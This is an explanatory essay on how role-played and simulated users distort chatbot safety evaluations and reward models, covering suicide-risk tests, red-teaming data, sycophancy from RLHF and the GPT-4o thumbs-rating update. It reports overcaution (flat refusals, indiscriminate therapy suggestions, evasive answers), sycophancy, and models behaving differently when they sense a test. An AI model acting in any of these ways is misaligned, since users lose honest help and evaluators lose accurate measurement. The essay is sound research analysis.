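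Across 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, the failure rate on the safety criteria was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the researchers told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and instructed it to put safety first. A chatbot counted as failing a criterion if it failed it in any version of a case, so these rates are not the share of conversations that went badly. The instruction greatly reduced replies that encouraged emotional dependence, but chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases with or without it.

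Failure rates depended heavily on how the teenager reacted. Without the extra instruction, failures on the rule against diagnosing mental illness rose by 11.8 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a limit instead of accepting it. Failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when the teenager declined outside help. A test with users as cooperative as the simulated pain patients would miss these failures.

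On five of the 22 criteria, how much the teenager disclosed made less difference than how they reacted, which is mildly reassuring if role-played users state their problems too plainly. But plain statements did make risks easier to recognize. Where chatbots produced a written record of their reasoning, they identified the warning sign as a safety concern in 69% of opening turns and in 89% of turns after the teenager had disclosed it in full. A worker who states the danger in the first message is therefore giving the system an easier test than a teenager who hints at it.

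### Who can tell whether a simulated user is realistic

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. They rejected human role-players because asking people to play such users raises ethical questions, and because human conversations are expensive and hard to produce in large numbers. Instead, a language model plays 100 invented people with different levels of risk and openness.

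Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians check an earlier version with ten simulated users. The clinicians rated realism from 1 to 5 in 90 conversations. The median was 4 for how the simulated users presented their problems and 3 for how they communicated. The clinicians also judged which of three levels of openness each user had shown in disclosing their distress. Their answer matched the researchers' instruction in only 36.5% of ratings, while random guesses would match about a third of the time. The simulation therefore had almost no control over openness, although most of the errors were by one level. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers confidence in the test, because reticent users are the hardest for a chatbot to recognize as at risk.

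The simulation controlled the level of risk better. Clinicians' ratings matched the instructed level 71.6% of the time, and in nearly all the mismatches they rated the risk lower than intended. Either the simulated users understated the danger or the clinicians missed it. If the simulated users understated it as genuine users do, that would be realistic, but the ratings are not enough to tell.

For SAFE-Teen, four clinicians compared two language models that could play the teenager. Of the chosen model's 12 ratings, seven were "very realistic" and five were "mostly realistic". The clinicians knew that the conversations were simulated, and no teenagers checked them. Clinicians know what teenagers say in a consulting room, which may differ from what teenagers type to a chatbot.

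Belli and colleagues raise the same problem with their own test, asking what the standard of realism should be. They point out that therapy transcripts are a poor standard because people tend to be much more direct with chatbots than with therapists. A simulated user could therefore seem unrealistic to a therapist and still be accurate, or the reverse.

A better check would mix simulated conversations with genuine ones from the same kind of product and test whether clinicians, former users and a computer program can tell them apart. If the program succeeds where people fail, as one did with genuine and imagined suicide notes, the features it used would show what the simulation gets wrong. The audited conversations with Ash would suit this test, but they contain sensitive disclosures and the researchers have not made them public.

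| Evaluation | Who wrote the user's messages | Can the user react to the tested reply? | Who judged the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamatis and colleagues, audit | Genuine users who shared their data | Yes | Software, then clinicians for some |
| Moore and colleagues, DelusionEval | 18 users who reported harm | No | A language model |
| Mock and colleagues, SAFE-Teen | Simulated teenagers | Yes | A language model, checked against clinicians |
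| Belli and colleagues, VERA-MH | Simulated users | Yes | A language model, checked against clinicians |

### Clinicians as judges

None of these evaluations relies on the user's opinion of the reply. In the VERA-MH check, three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between their majority view and a language model that used the same instructions was 0.81.

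In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians who rated an earlier set of conversations agreed only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect they were rating. Clinicians in the later study agreed about 75% of the time, after the researchers had divided the instructions into narrow questions and trained the clinicians. As with the actors in Rochester, better agreement does not show that the shared standard is right. When clinicians in the later study disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

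*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of situation, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users receive a bad answer.

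Clinicians can judge better than paid role-players whether a reply misses a warning sign, but they cannot tell from a transcript whether the person will call a helpline. In SAFE-Teen, some chatbots identified a risk in their reasoning but skipped a required step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. The automated judge failed 68% of those replies. Pressing a teenager who has just refused help may meet the clinicians' criteria but also end the conversation. Only following up with genuine users could show which approach gets more of them to a person who can help.

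### Medical advice for an illness on a card

Medical questions often have a correct answer that does not depend on the patient's opinion, so role-played users should be suitable for studying them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, with responses ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while others used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

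When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a model. Those using a model often left out important details and sometimes overlooked a correct suggestion in its reply.

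The 60-point fall was in naming a condition, and the fall in choosing what to do was only about 12 points. That choice matters more for safety, since a person who goes to hospital in time does not need to know the name of the illness. The models, including GPT-4o, are also old by now. Newer ones know more medicine, but knowledge was not the main obstacle, so they will help only as far as they are better at getting information from people and explaining what to do with it.

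The participants were role-playing, so the result needs the same scrutiny as other role-played data. People who are really ill might do worse. A scenario already lists the symptoms that matter, but a woman with a real headache has to decide whether to mention her stiff neck, her new pillow and last week's cold. She may also be in pain, frightened, or hoping to hear that she doesn't need a hospital.

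A person who is actually sick might also do better than a participant playing the part. If the chatbot asks whether light hurts her eyes, she can look at a lamp, while the participant can only reread the card. The mystery shoppers who phoned vets had the same problem when receptionists asked about an animal that did not exist. A sick person also has more reason than a paid participant to read the whole reply and ask again.

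The direction of the gap may therefore depend on the chatbot. Genuine patients are at a disadvantage when the chatbot leaves them to choose what to tell it, but at an advantage when it asks good questions, because they know the answers. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated users, whose results did not predict the human participants' failures. The human role-players therefore revealed a problem that the cheaper simulations missed, although its size among people who are actually ill remains unknown.

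Google's AMIE, a research system for medical conversations, asks the questions itself. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2025), trained actors presented 159 cases by text chat to AMIE and to primary care doctors, without knowing which they were talking to. AMIE diagnosed the cases more accurately than the doctors did. Specialist doctors rated it higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

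This study and Bean and colleagues' tested different things, which may explain why their results look opposite. The actors had learned their cases and were used to answering a doctor's questions, so AMIE got clear information when it asked. They also did not have to decide what to do next. The judgment gap is a concern for the actors' ratings of warmth and trust, because actors and real patients in Rochester ranked the same doctors very differently. It should have little effect on the specialists' ratings of the diagnosis, since the researchers knew what each case was supposed to be. The doctors were also not used to working by text chat.

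Google has since tried AMIE with real patients. In a feasibility study reported in 2026, 100 people chatted with the system before an appointment at an American medical centre. Clinicians supervised the conversations live and never had to stop one for safety reasons, and patients were largely satisfied. This is encouraging about safety under supervision, but it does not show how well the actors had stood in for patients, because no actors presented these patients' complaints for comparison.

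### People paid to ask for harm

Developers also pay red-teamers to try to make an AI system produce something harmful, so that the developer can find the weakness and train it away. Anthropic's early red-teamers played people with aims such as planning a bank robbery, or tried to provoke abusive language. They were enacted users too, because they did not have the aims of the people they played.

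These workers saw two replies at each turn and chose the more harmful one, which the conversation then continued from. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be able to fully trick the model, so that the researchers could see how harmful its replies would get. The reward model then learned to score the rejected, less harmful reply higher. In early trials, asking workers to provoke harm but pick the least harmful reply confused some of them and led to mistakes in the data.

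Because every conversation continued from the worse reply, the conversations got worse as they went on, and after the first turn the data rarely contained a good way to handle a harmful request. The model learned what to avoid but not what to do instead, and a flat refusal was enough to earn a high score. Bai and colleagues had hoped for something closer to a hostage negotiator, who would explain the problem with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it.

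At one stage many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more requests for ordinary help. They also recommended that others collect data in which workers choose the better reply.

Red-teaming differs from the other uses of role-play because the developer does not want to satisfy the genuine user. A real bank robber's preferences would be worthless as training data, so it does no harm that the worker doesn't share them. But the worker must still judge correctly what is harmful. A worker who doesn't know the subject may judge a reply that sounds alarming but is useless in practice to be more harmful than a dull one that would help a criminal.

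The requests probably differ too. A red-teamer succeeds when the model says something it shouldn't, and may have many such tasks to finish. Someone who means harm needs a result that works, may know the subject well, and has good reason to look like an ordinary user. Red-team data may therefore contain too many openly harmful requests and too few that look harmless. This is an inference from the two groups' goals, since Bai and colleagues did not compare their workers' requests with real misuse.

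The opposite error affects far more people. A nurse, a novelist and a worried parent may all ask about overdoses, and red-team data contains none of them, because everyone in it is playing someone with bad intentions. Suppose that a share p of the people who send a certain message mean harm, that answering one of them does harm h, and that refusing an innocent person costs c. Refusing is then the better policy when

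p × h > (1 − p) × c

In red-team data, every request comes from someone playing a malicious user, so refusing is always the better response. If only one in a hundred real senders means harm, refusing is better only when the harm from helping that person is more than 99 times the harm from refusing one of the others. Some requests are dangerous enough to pass that test, but many that merely sound alarming are not. Red-teamers can help estimate the harm from answering by showing what a model would give away, but they can't show what share of real senders mean harm.

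The fourth published test that Stamatis and colleagues ran shows how caution can leave users without a direct answer. It consists of 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. One of the least risky asks how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Ash answered it directly in 7% of attempts, while the three GPT-5 models always did. Asked which online resources are best for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time and GPT-5.1 every time.

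A less direct reply might ask what had prompted the question. That could be right for someone at risk but irritate a student writing an essay. Stamatis and colleagues accept that they can't use their figures to distinguish good judgment from indiscriminate avoidance. Ratings from workers playing the student would not settle this either, because the developer also needs to know how many of the people who ask are students.

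All of these tests rely on the system responding to an enacted request as it would to a genuine one. Recent AI models sometimes produce text suggesting that they are being tested, and they may then respond differently, as a doctor might after recognizing that a patient is an actor. A model might mistake even genuine transcripts for tests, since Moore and colleagues had replaced users' names with invented ones, some with professional titles that look odd in a casual chat.

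## How errors from enacted users pass into a trained model

Enacted users differ from genuine ones in both their messages and their judgments, and a reward model learns these differences as if they were traits of genuine users. Collecting more data reduces some of the resulting error but not the rest, which can grow when a developer trains a system to score well on the reward model.

### Splitting the error in two

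Suppose a developer wants to know whether a system should open its replies to bereaved people with reassurance or with practical help. The developer needs the share of genuine users who would prefer the reassuring reply, taken over the conversations that genuine users really have. Let pG(x) be the share of genuine users' conversations that are of kind x, and rG(x) the share of genuine users who prefer the reassuring reply in a conversation of that kind. Then

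target = sum over all x of pG(x) × rG(x)

Enacted users have their own mix of conversations, pE(x), and their own preferences, rE(x), so their data measure

data = sum over all x of pE(x) × rE(x)

To separate the causes of the error, imagine genuine users judging the conversations that enacted users wrote. Adding that quantity and subtracting it again gives

data − target = sum of (pE(x) − pG(x)) × rG(x) + sum of pE(x) × (rE(x) − rG(x))

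The sum before the plus sign is the input gap, because only the mix of conversations changes and the preferences are still those of genuine users. The sum after it is the judgment gap, because only the judges change.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Kind of conversation | Share among genuine users | Share among enacted users | Genuine users who prefer reassurance | Enacted users who prefer reassurance |
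|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the death | 20% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Opens with a practical question | 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The target preference for reassurance is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, so genuine users slightly favour practical help. The role-played data give 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%, a large majority for reassurance. The input gap accounts for 18 points of the 30-point error, and the judgment gap accounts for 12.

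Those contributions depend on which comparison we make. If we imagine enacted users judging genuine users' conversations, the same 30 points divide into 12 for the input gap and 18 for the judgment gap. In this example, workers misjudge most in the kinds of conversation they seldom write, so part of the error comes from both gaps together and could count towards either. Anyone who says that most of a dataset's error comes from bad scripts should therefore say which comparison they made.

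A large and varied enacted dataset can close the input gap, but no amount of enacted data closes the judgment gap. A reward model scores each reply in the context of its conversation, so with enough examples of each kind, it could learn the workers' 80% and 60% separately instead of averaging over the mix. Applied to genuine users' conversations, those figures give 64%, which is still 18 points too high, entirely because of the judgment gap. Closing the input gap also requires workers to write at least some messages like those of genuine users. If no worker asks about a phone contract, the reward model has to extrapolate from messages that announce a death.

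### Errors that shrink a difference and errors that reverse it

Suppose a single message has two replies, one reassuring and one practical, and genuine users' choices would give the practical reply a score of 2 and the reassuring one a score of 1 (these numbers are also made up). The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that 73% of genuine users would choose the practical reply.

Workers might share genuine users' 73% preference for the practical reply but make 40% of their choices at random because they are tired or in a hurry. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes inattentive users similarly, as people who might pick either of two models with equal probability. The practical reply wins 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50%, or 64%, of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.57 points instead of 1. Random choices pull a majority towards 50% but never past it, so the practical reply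 stays ahead. Collecting more data makes the 64% estimate more precise but does not move it back towards 73%.

Alternatively, workers might pay full attention but all value reassurance 1.5 points more than genuine users do. The reassuring reply then scores 2.5 against the other reply's 2, and 62% of workers choose it. This ranking is wrong, and hiring more workers with the same taste would only make the developer more confident in it.

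A shared error is more likely to reverse the order of two replies when they are close in quality. A 1.5-point bonus for reassurance reverses every pair in which the practical reply is better by less than 1.5 points. It doesn't change the order when the reassuring reply is far worse, for instance because it overlooks a suicide risk, or when both replies are equally reassuring. Enacted data can therefore be wrong on close comparisons even if it looks accurate on easy ones.

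*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same distinction to raters' states of mind. In its model, raters in each state have their own Bradley-Terry scores, and the reward model learns from the average of the resulting choices. States that vary independently around a stable preference act like noise, but a state that most raters share shifts the average, however many raters there are. The paper is about annotators worn down by distressing material, and it presents this effect as a hypothesis, without data. The model applies at least as well to calm workers, since nearly everyone who plays a bereaved user is calmer than a person whose mother has just died.

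Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two workers correlate at only 0.1, the average of 100 workers is about as precise as the average of nine independent ones. Even inconsistency isn't always random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it was biased in a particular direction.

### How training enlarges a small error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a developer trains a system to raise its reward score. In the ideal case, the share of each reply after training is proportional to

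share before training × e^(β × score)

where β is the strength of the optimization. It is larger when the developer penalizes the system less for straying from its starting point. Suppose the system starts by giving the reassuring and the practical reply equally often, and β is 4. The invented workers then produce these results:

| Who chose | Choices for the practical reply | Learned lead of the practical reply | Practical replies after training |
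|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 73% | 1.00 | 98% |
| Workers who choose at random 40% of the time | 64% | 0.57 | 91% |
| Workers who overvalue reassurance | 38% | −0.50 | 12% |

Random error does little harm here, because the system still learns to give the reply that genuine users prefer. But when 62% of workers share the same error, the system learns to give the less preferred reply 88% of the time.

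Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement with users' mistaken beliefs more common when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with the highest scores. To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, increasing the number of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

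Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because people favour replies that match their own beliefs. If so, a worker who plays a user with a mistaken belief should rate replies with less bias than a genuine user, because the worker doesn't hold that belief. Shapira and colleagues did not test this. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels do not support it, since people who had only imagined a quarrel rewarded agreement at least as much as people who had been in one.

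### Picking the best of 16 replies

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by generating several replies and showing the user the one with the highest score. Suppose there are 16 replies, and that enacted and genuine users' scores for them are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.45. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of enacted score predicts 0.45 of a standard deviation of genuine score, so the expected gain for genuine users is

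0.45 × 1.77 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations

If enacted users' scores correlated perfectly with genuine users' scores, picking the best of 16 replies would gain 1.77. Picking the best of only three replies by genuine users' scores would gain 0.85, slightly more than picking the best of 16 by enacted users' scores. In about one case in five, genuine users would think the reply picked from those 16 by enacted users' scores was worse than the average candidate. To gain 1.77 with enacted users' scores, the developer would need to choose from more than 10,000 replies.

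The figure of 0.45 comes from patients' and actors' average ratings of doctors in Rochester and is not an estimate for AI. The calculation requires the correlation across replies to the same message, which could be much higher or lower. The gain is proportional to this correlation, so it would be 1.59 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.35 at 0.2.

The assumption of normality may also be too optimistic. It implies that the two scores are as strongly related among the best replies as among ordinary ones. But if enacted users give their highest scores to excessively reassuring replies, genuine users may like those replies less than moderately reassuring ones. Adding candidates would then make the chosen reply worse.

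### A controlled test of the user's turns

The closest controlled experiment used language models, not people, to play the users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small AI assistant, each in conversation with a different simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play a person with a given goal. Another was the same model, further trained on the users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations to write more like real users.

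Afterwards, 283 people each wrote a text with help from two assistants whose replies appeared side by side. Each person chose the better reply for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against untrained | 51% | 47% to 55% |
| Trained with the model fitted to real messages, against untrained | 58% | 54% to 62% |
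| Trained with the fitted model, against trained with the role-playing one | 57% | 53% to 61% |

Training against the role-playing model therefore made no difference that people could detect, even though it raised the assistant's score in conversations with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored only 72.9 with the fitted model. An assistant trained with the fitted model scored 82.5 with that model and 88.7 with the role-playing one. A developer who tested the first assistant only with the role-playing model would have missed the problem.

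Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, describe a similar pitfall in building simulated users. They trained one model to imitate 10,000 synthetic replies to Reddit posts and another to imitate about 10,000 replies by real people. The training reward rose steadily with the synthetic replies but barely changed with the real ones. The synthetic replies agreed or disagreed with a post for mostly the same few reasons, while real people also mocked the post or changed the terms of the discussion.

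The experiment by Suh and colleagues isolates the effect of the user's turns because the rewards came from the same source in every condition. Two language models read each finished conversation and scored it from 0 to 10 under the same instructions, and no human ratings entered the training. The differences between the assistants must therefore come from what the simulated users wrote, which corresponds to the input gap. The experiment does not measure the effect of the judgment gap. To do that, researchers would have to keep the conversations fixed and train one reward model on enacted users' choices and another on genuine users' choices.

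The role-playing model also wrote its own opening messages, while conversations with the fitted model began with real ones, so part of the advantage could come from the openings. Suh and colleagues tested this on WildBench, which uses language models to check an assistant's next reply in 1,024 real conversations against a list of requirements. When the role-playing model also started from real openings, the assistant trained with the fitted model still won 60% of the comparisons. Giving the role-playing model varied personalities, such as an impatient one, reduced this only to 58.5%. Even the simplest version of role-play, however, produced an assistant that beat the untrained one 55% of the time.

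The fitted model's advantage was largest in creative writing, where the share of requirements met was about 13 percentage points higher. Its advantage was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. The gap between enacted and genuine users should follow the same pattern across tasks. Larger fitted models produced a clear improvement, but larger role-playing models did not.

Real messages seem to matter more than simulation. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write the next reply in real WildChat conversations. On WildBench, this assistant roughly tied with the one trained with the fitted model and beat all those trained with role-playing models, although the test closely resembled its training.

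How far these results apply to enacted users is uncertain. A person playing a user probably writes less predictably than a language model doing the same, so enacted conversations may do less harm in training. The assistants were also very small by current standards, and larger ones might be less affected by unrealistic users. The 283 judges were not quite genuine users either. They were paid, and they chose what to write from a list that included a blog post about taking up a new language as an adult, so the 58% win rate comes from people who had some choice of topic but did not need the text.

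### Role-players as the human standard

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' flights and shop orders. The simulated users were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Just 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated users tended to supply all the details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but more when most of the general-purpose models played the user, up to 77.8%.

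Simulated users also rated the agent generously. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length and the agent overall by 18%. But it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with human participants, simulated users made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones.

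The 451 people in the study by Zhou and colleagues were paid workers rather than customers, which the researchers list as a limitation. The workers read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and rules for playing the part. The researchers combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user scores 76.0, and separate groups of role-players score 92.7 when compared with one another. The index therefore measures how closely a simulated user resembles an enacted one, so a model could reach 92.7 and still have every fault that enacted users share.

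This could make simulated users look either better or worse than they are. Recruited callers to the Pittsburgh bus line were more patient than the public, and the system succeeded more often with them. If the same holds for τ-bench, the agent would score below 63.6% with real customers, and simulated users would differ even more from real customers than from role-players. For message length, the bias may be reversed. A worker who wants to finish has a reason to type three words, while a customer who wants a refund might explain the problem at length, as the pet owners did on the phone. The long messages of simulated users could then be closer to what real customers write than the role-players' short ones are.

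The benchmark could even penalize a model for being realistic. UserLM, which its developers fitted to WildChat users' messages much as Suh and colleagues fitted theirs, scores 62.0, below nearly all the general-purpose models in the main comparison. The agent also completed fewer tasks with UserLM and the other specialized models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialized models' trouble following complicated role instructions, not to more realistic behaviour, and cite the models' low index scores as evidence. They are probably right, since UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. But the index compares models with role-players, so its scores cannot be used to tell whether UserLM also lost points for behaving like a real user.

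The role-players' judgments of success have a similar weakness. τ-bench automatically checks whether the agent left the database in the expected state. The role-players judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about, and the check does have known errors. Still, a role-player who will never board the flight can easily overlook a wrong date that a real customer would discover by the time they reached the airport.

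Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that role-players cannot serve as the standard for decisions, because their task gives them the wish to act. A person told to book a flight never really decides against it. Better acting would not solve this problem. Role-players can be impatient, rude or vague and still follow their instructions to the end, so their behavior can't show how often real customers give up.

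### Simulated users compared with genuine ones

Studies that use genuine users as the standard find faults that are harder to correct than excessive politeness. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) takes WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said, and compares the user's next message with what a simulated user wrote at the same point. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulated user, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

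That model seemed to respond mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that another language model judged incorrect, the simulated user objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained what was wrong with it, contradicting the belief it was supposed to hold. An assistant trained against this model would get little practice with users who are pleased when it agrees with their mistakes.

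Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had a different fault. When simulating users, they pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, as real users do, but at least twice as often as real users in both cases. Huang's study is weakened by its use of language models for labelling, by the fact that the assistants' challenges and endorsements came in different kinds of conversation, and by the omission from its main figures of users who left. But it shows that a developer can't correct simulated users by making them all a little less agreeable.

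Chen's data come from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent chatted with parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of 374 conversations, Chen gave a simulated parent the conversation so far and had it write the next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

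Among parents who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages seemed to weigh up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. For buyers, Chen describes an almost exact match in average closeness to buying, but simulated buyers still weighed up the purchase more often than real buyers, in 46.6% of messages compared with 33.7%.

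Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient. The simulated parents became more reluctant, which brought the average close to the real one. But buyers became more reluctant as well as non-buyers, so simulated buyers now seemed less interested than real ones, an error that a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

The error was largest after a sales pitch, where it would do the most damage in training. Simulated parents then seemed to be considering the purchase in 75% of their messages, compared with 45% for real parents. The two groups hardly differed after a neutral question. An agent trained on the simulated parents would therefore learn to pitch more than it should. These results come from one service in one country, and the parents were deciding about money, not looking for comfort. But people also leave emotional support conversations. A grieving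 woman might answer a list of sleep tips with "ok thanks" and close the app. A simulated user in her place might ask for more tips, and a system trained on that conversation would learn to give them.

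## What feedback from genuine users gets wrong

The comparisons so far have mostly used genuine users' judgments as the standard and counted any departure as an error. That is reasonable if a developer wants to know what users like. But the developer may also want to know what users will endorse later or what serves them, and a rating given straight after a reply doesn't directly measure either.

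A genuine user's thumbs-up records what she liked, which may differ from what she endorses later or what served her. Suppose a bereaved woman likes a reply that told her that her sister never cared. A month later, she may still be glad that somebody took her side, or she may wish she had phoned her sister before emptying the flat. The developer has to ask her again to find out. If the sister had stayed away because she was ill and hiding it, the reply did harm even if the woman never finds out and remains grateful. To learn whether the reply served her, the developer needs evidence besides her opinion, and somebody has to decide what counts as serving her.

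### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

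An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a balanced reply 1 point above an agreeing one, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the balanced reply leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

At a weight of 10%, the balanced reply still leads by 0.7 points. Above one third, training favours agreement, although neither signal has changed.

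Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests used thumbs ratings among other measures. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so users' taste for flattery would have raised its score in both training and testing. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

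The episode doesn't prove that thumbs data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, published no figures, and had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But it also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the release, before it decided that something was wrong, so genuine users may have helped expose the problem as well as create it.

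### Approval of worrying conversations

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude point to a similar problem in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Examples include an AI that confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, declares a partner "toxic", or writes every message a user sends to a romantic interest. Severe potential for each of the three harms appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one or more of them.

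The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise simply because people who ask for relationship advice rate more generously than programmers.

When the conversation also showed that harm had occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Conversations with signs that a user had sent a message the AI wrote and then regretted it, such as the remark "it wasn't me", had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was above average where users had adopted a false belief, and most of these users went on believing it. Asking users again later could therefore reveal a regretted message but would often miss a false belief, because the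 user still endorses the conversation that encouraged it.

The low ratings after regret partly result from the method, since the researchers identified many of these cases by users' expressions of regret. A conversation with the potential for harm also may not have caused any. For example, a user who asks for help with a break-up message may approve because the message was good. The users never rated an alternative reply, so the data can't show that they would have preferred the worrying one. Sharma and colleagues infer only that users would have rated these conversations lower if they had noticed the problem and minded it.

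Raw thumbs ratings may also differ from what a reward model learns. The researchers used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies much, whereas the thumbs ratings would suggest a strong preference for them.

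### Choosing the agreeable assistant

In the experiments on imagined and real quarrels, participants rated agreeing replies more highly, but none of them chose between an agreeing reply and a critical one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave people that choice in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discuss it briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the participant's views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them.

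When asked which version they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one (confidence interval about 50% to 59%), compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice. The wording of the question matters, because someone might want to keep talking to one assistant but trust another with a decision. Still, nearly half of the participants chose a version that did not flatter them, so a developer who trained only on the majority's choice would disappoint many users.

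In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI discussed personal topics with it in 12 sessions. People with the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral version. But over the three weeks they reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this measure as exploratory. If the difference is real, asking for a rating after every session would not have revealed it, because people would have rated the sycophantic version higher each time.

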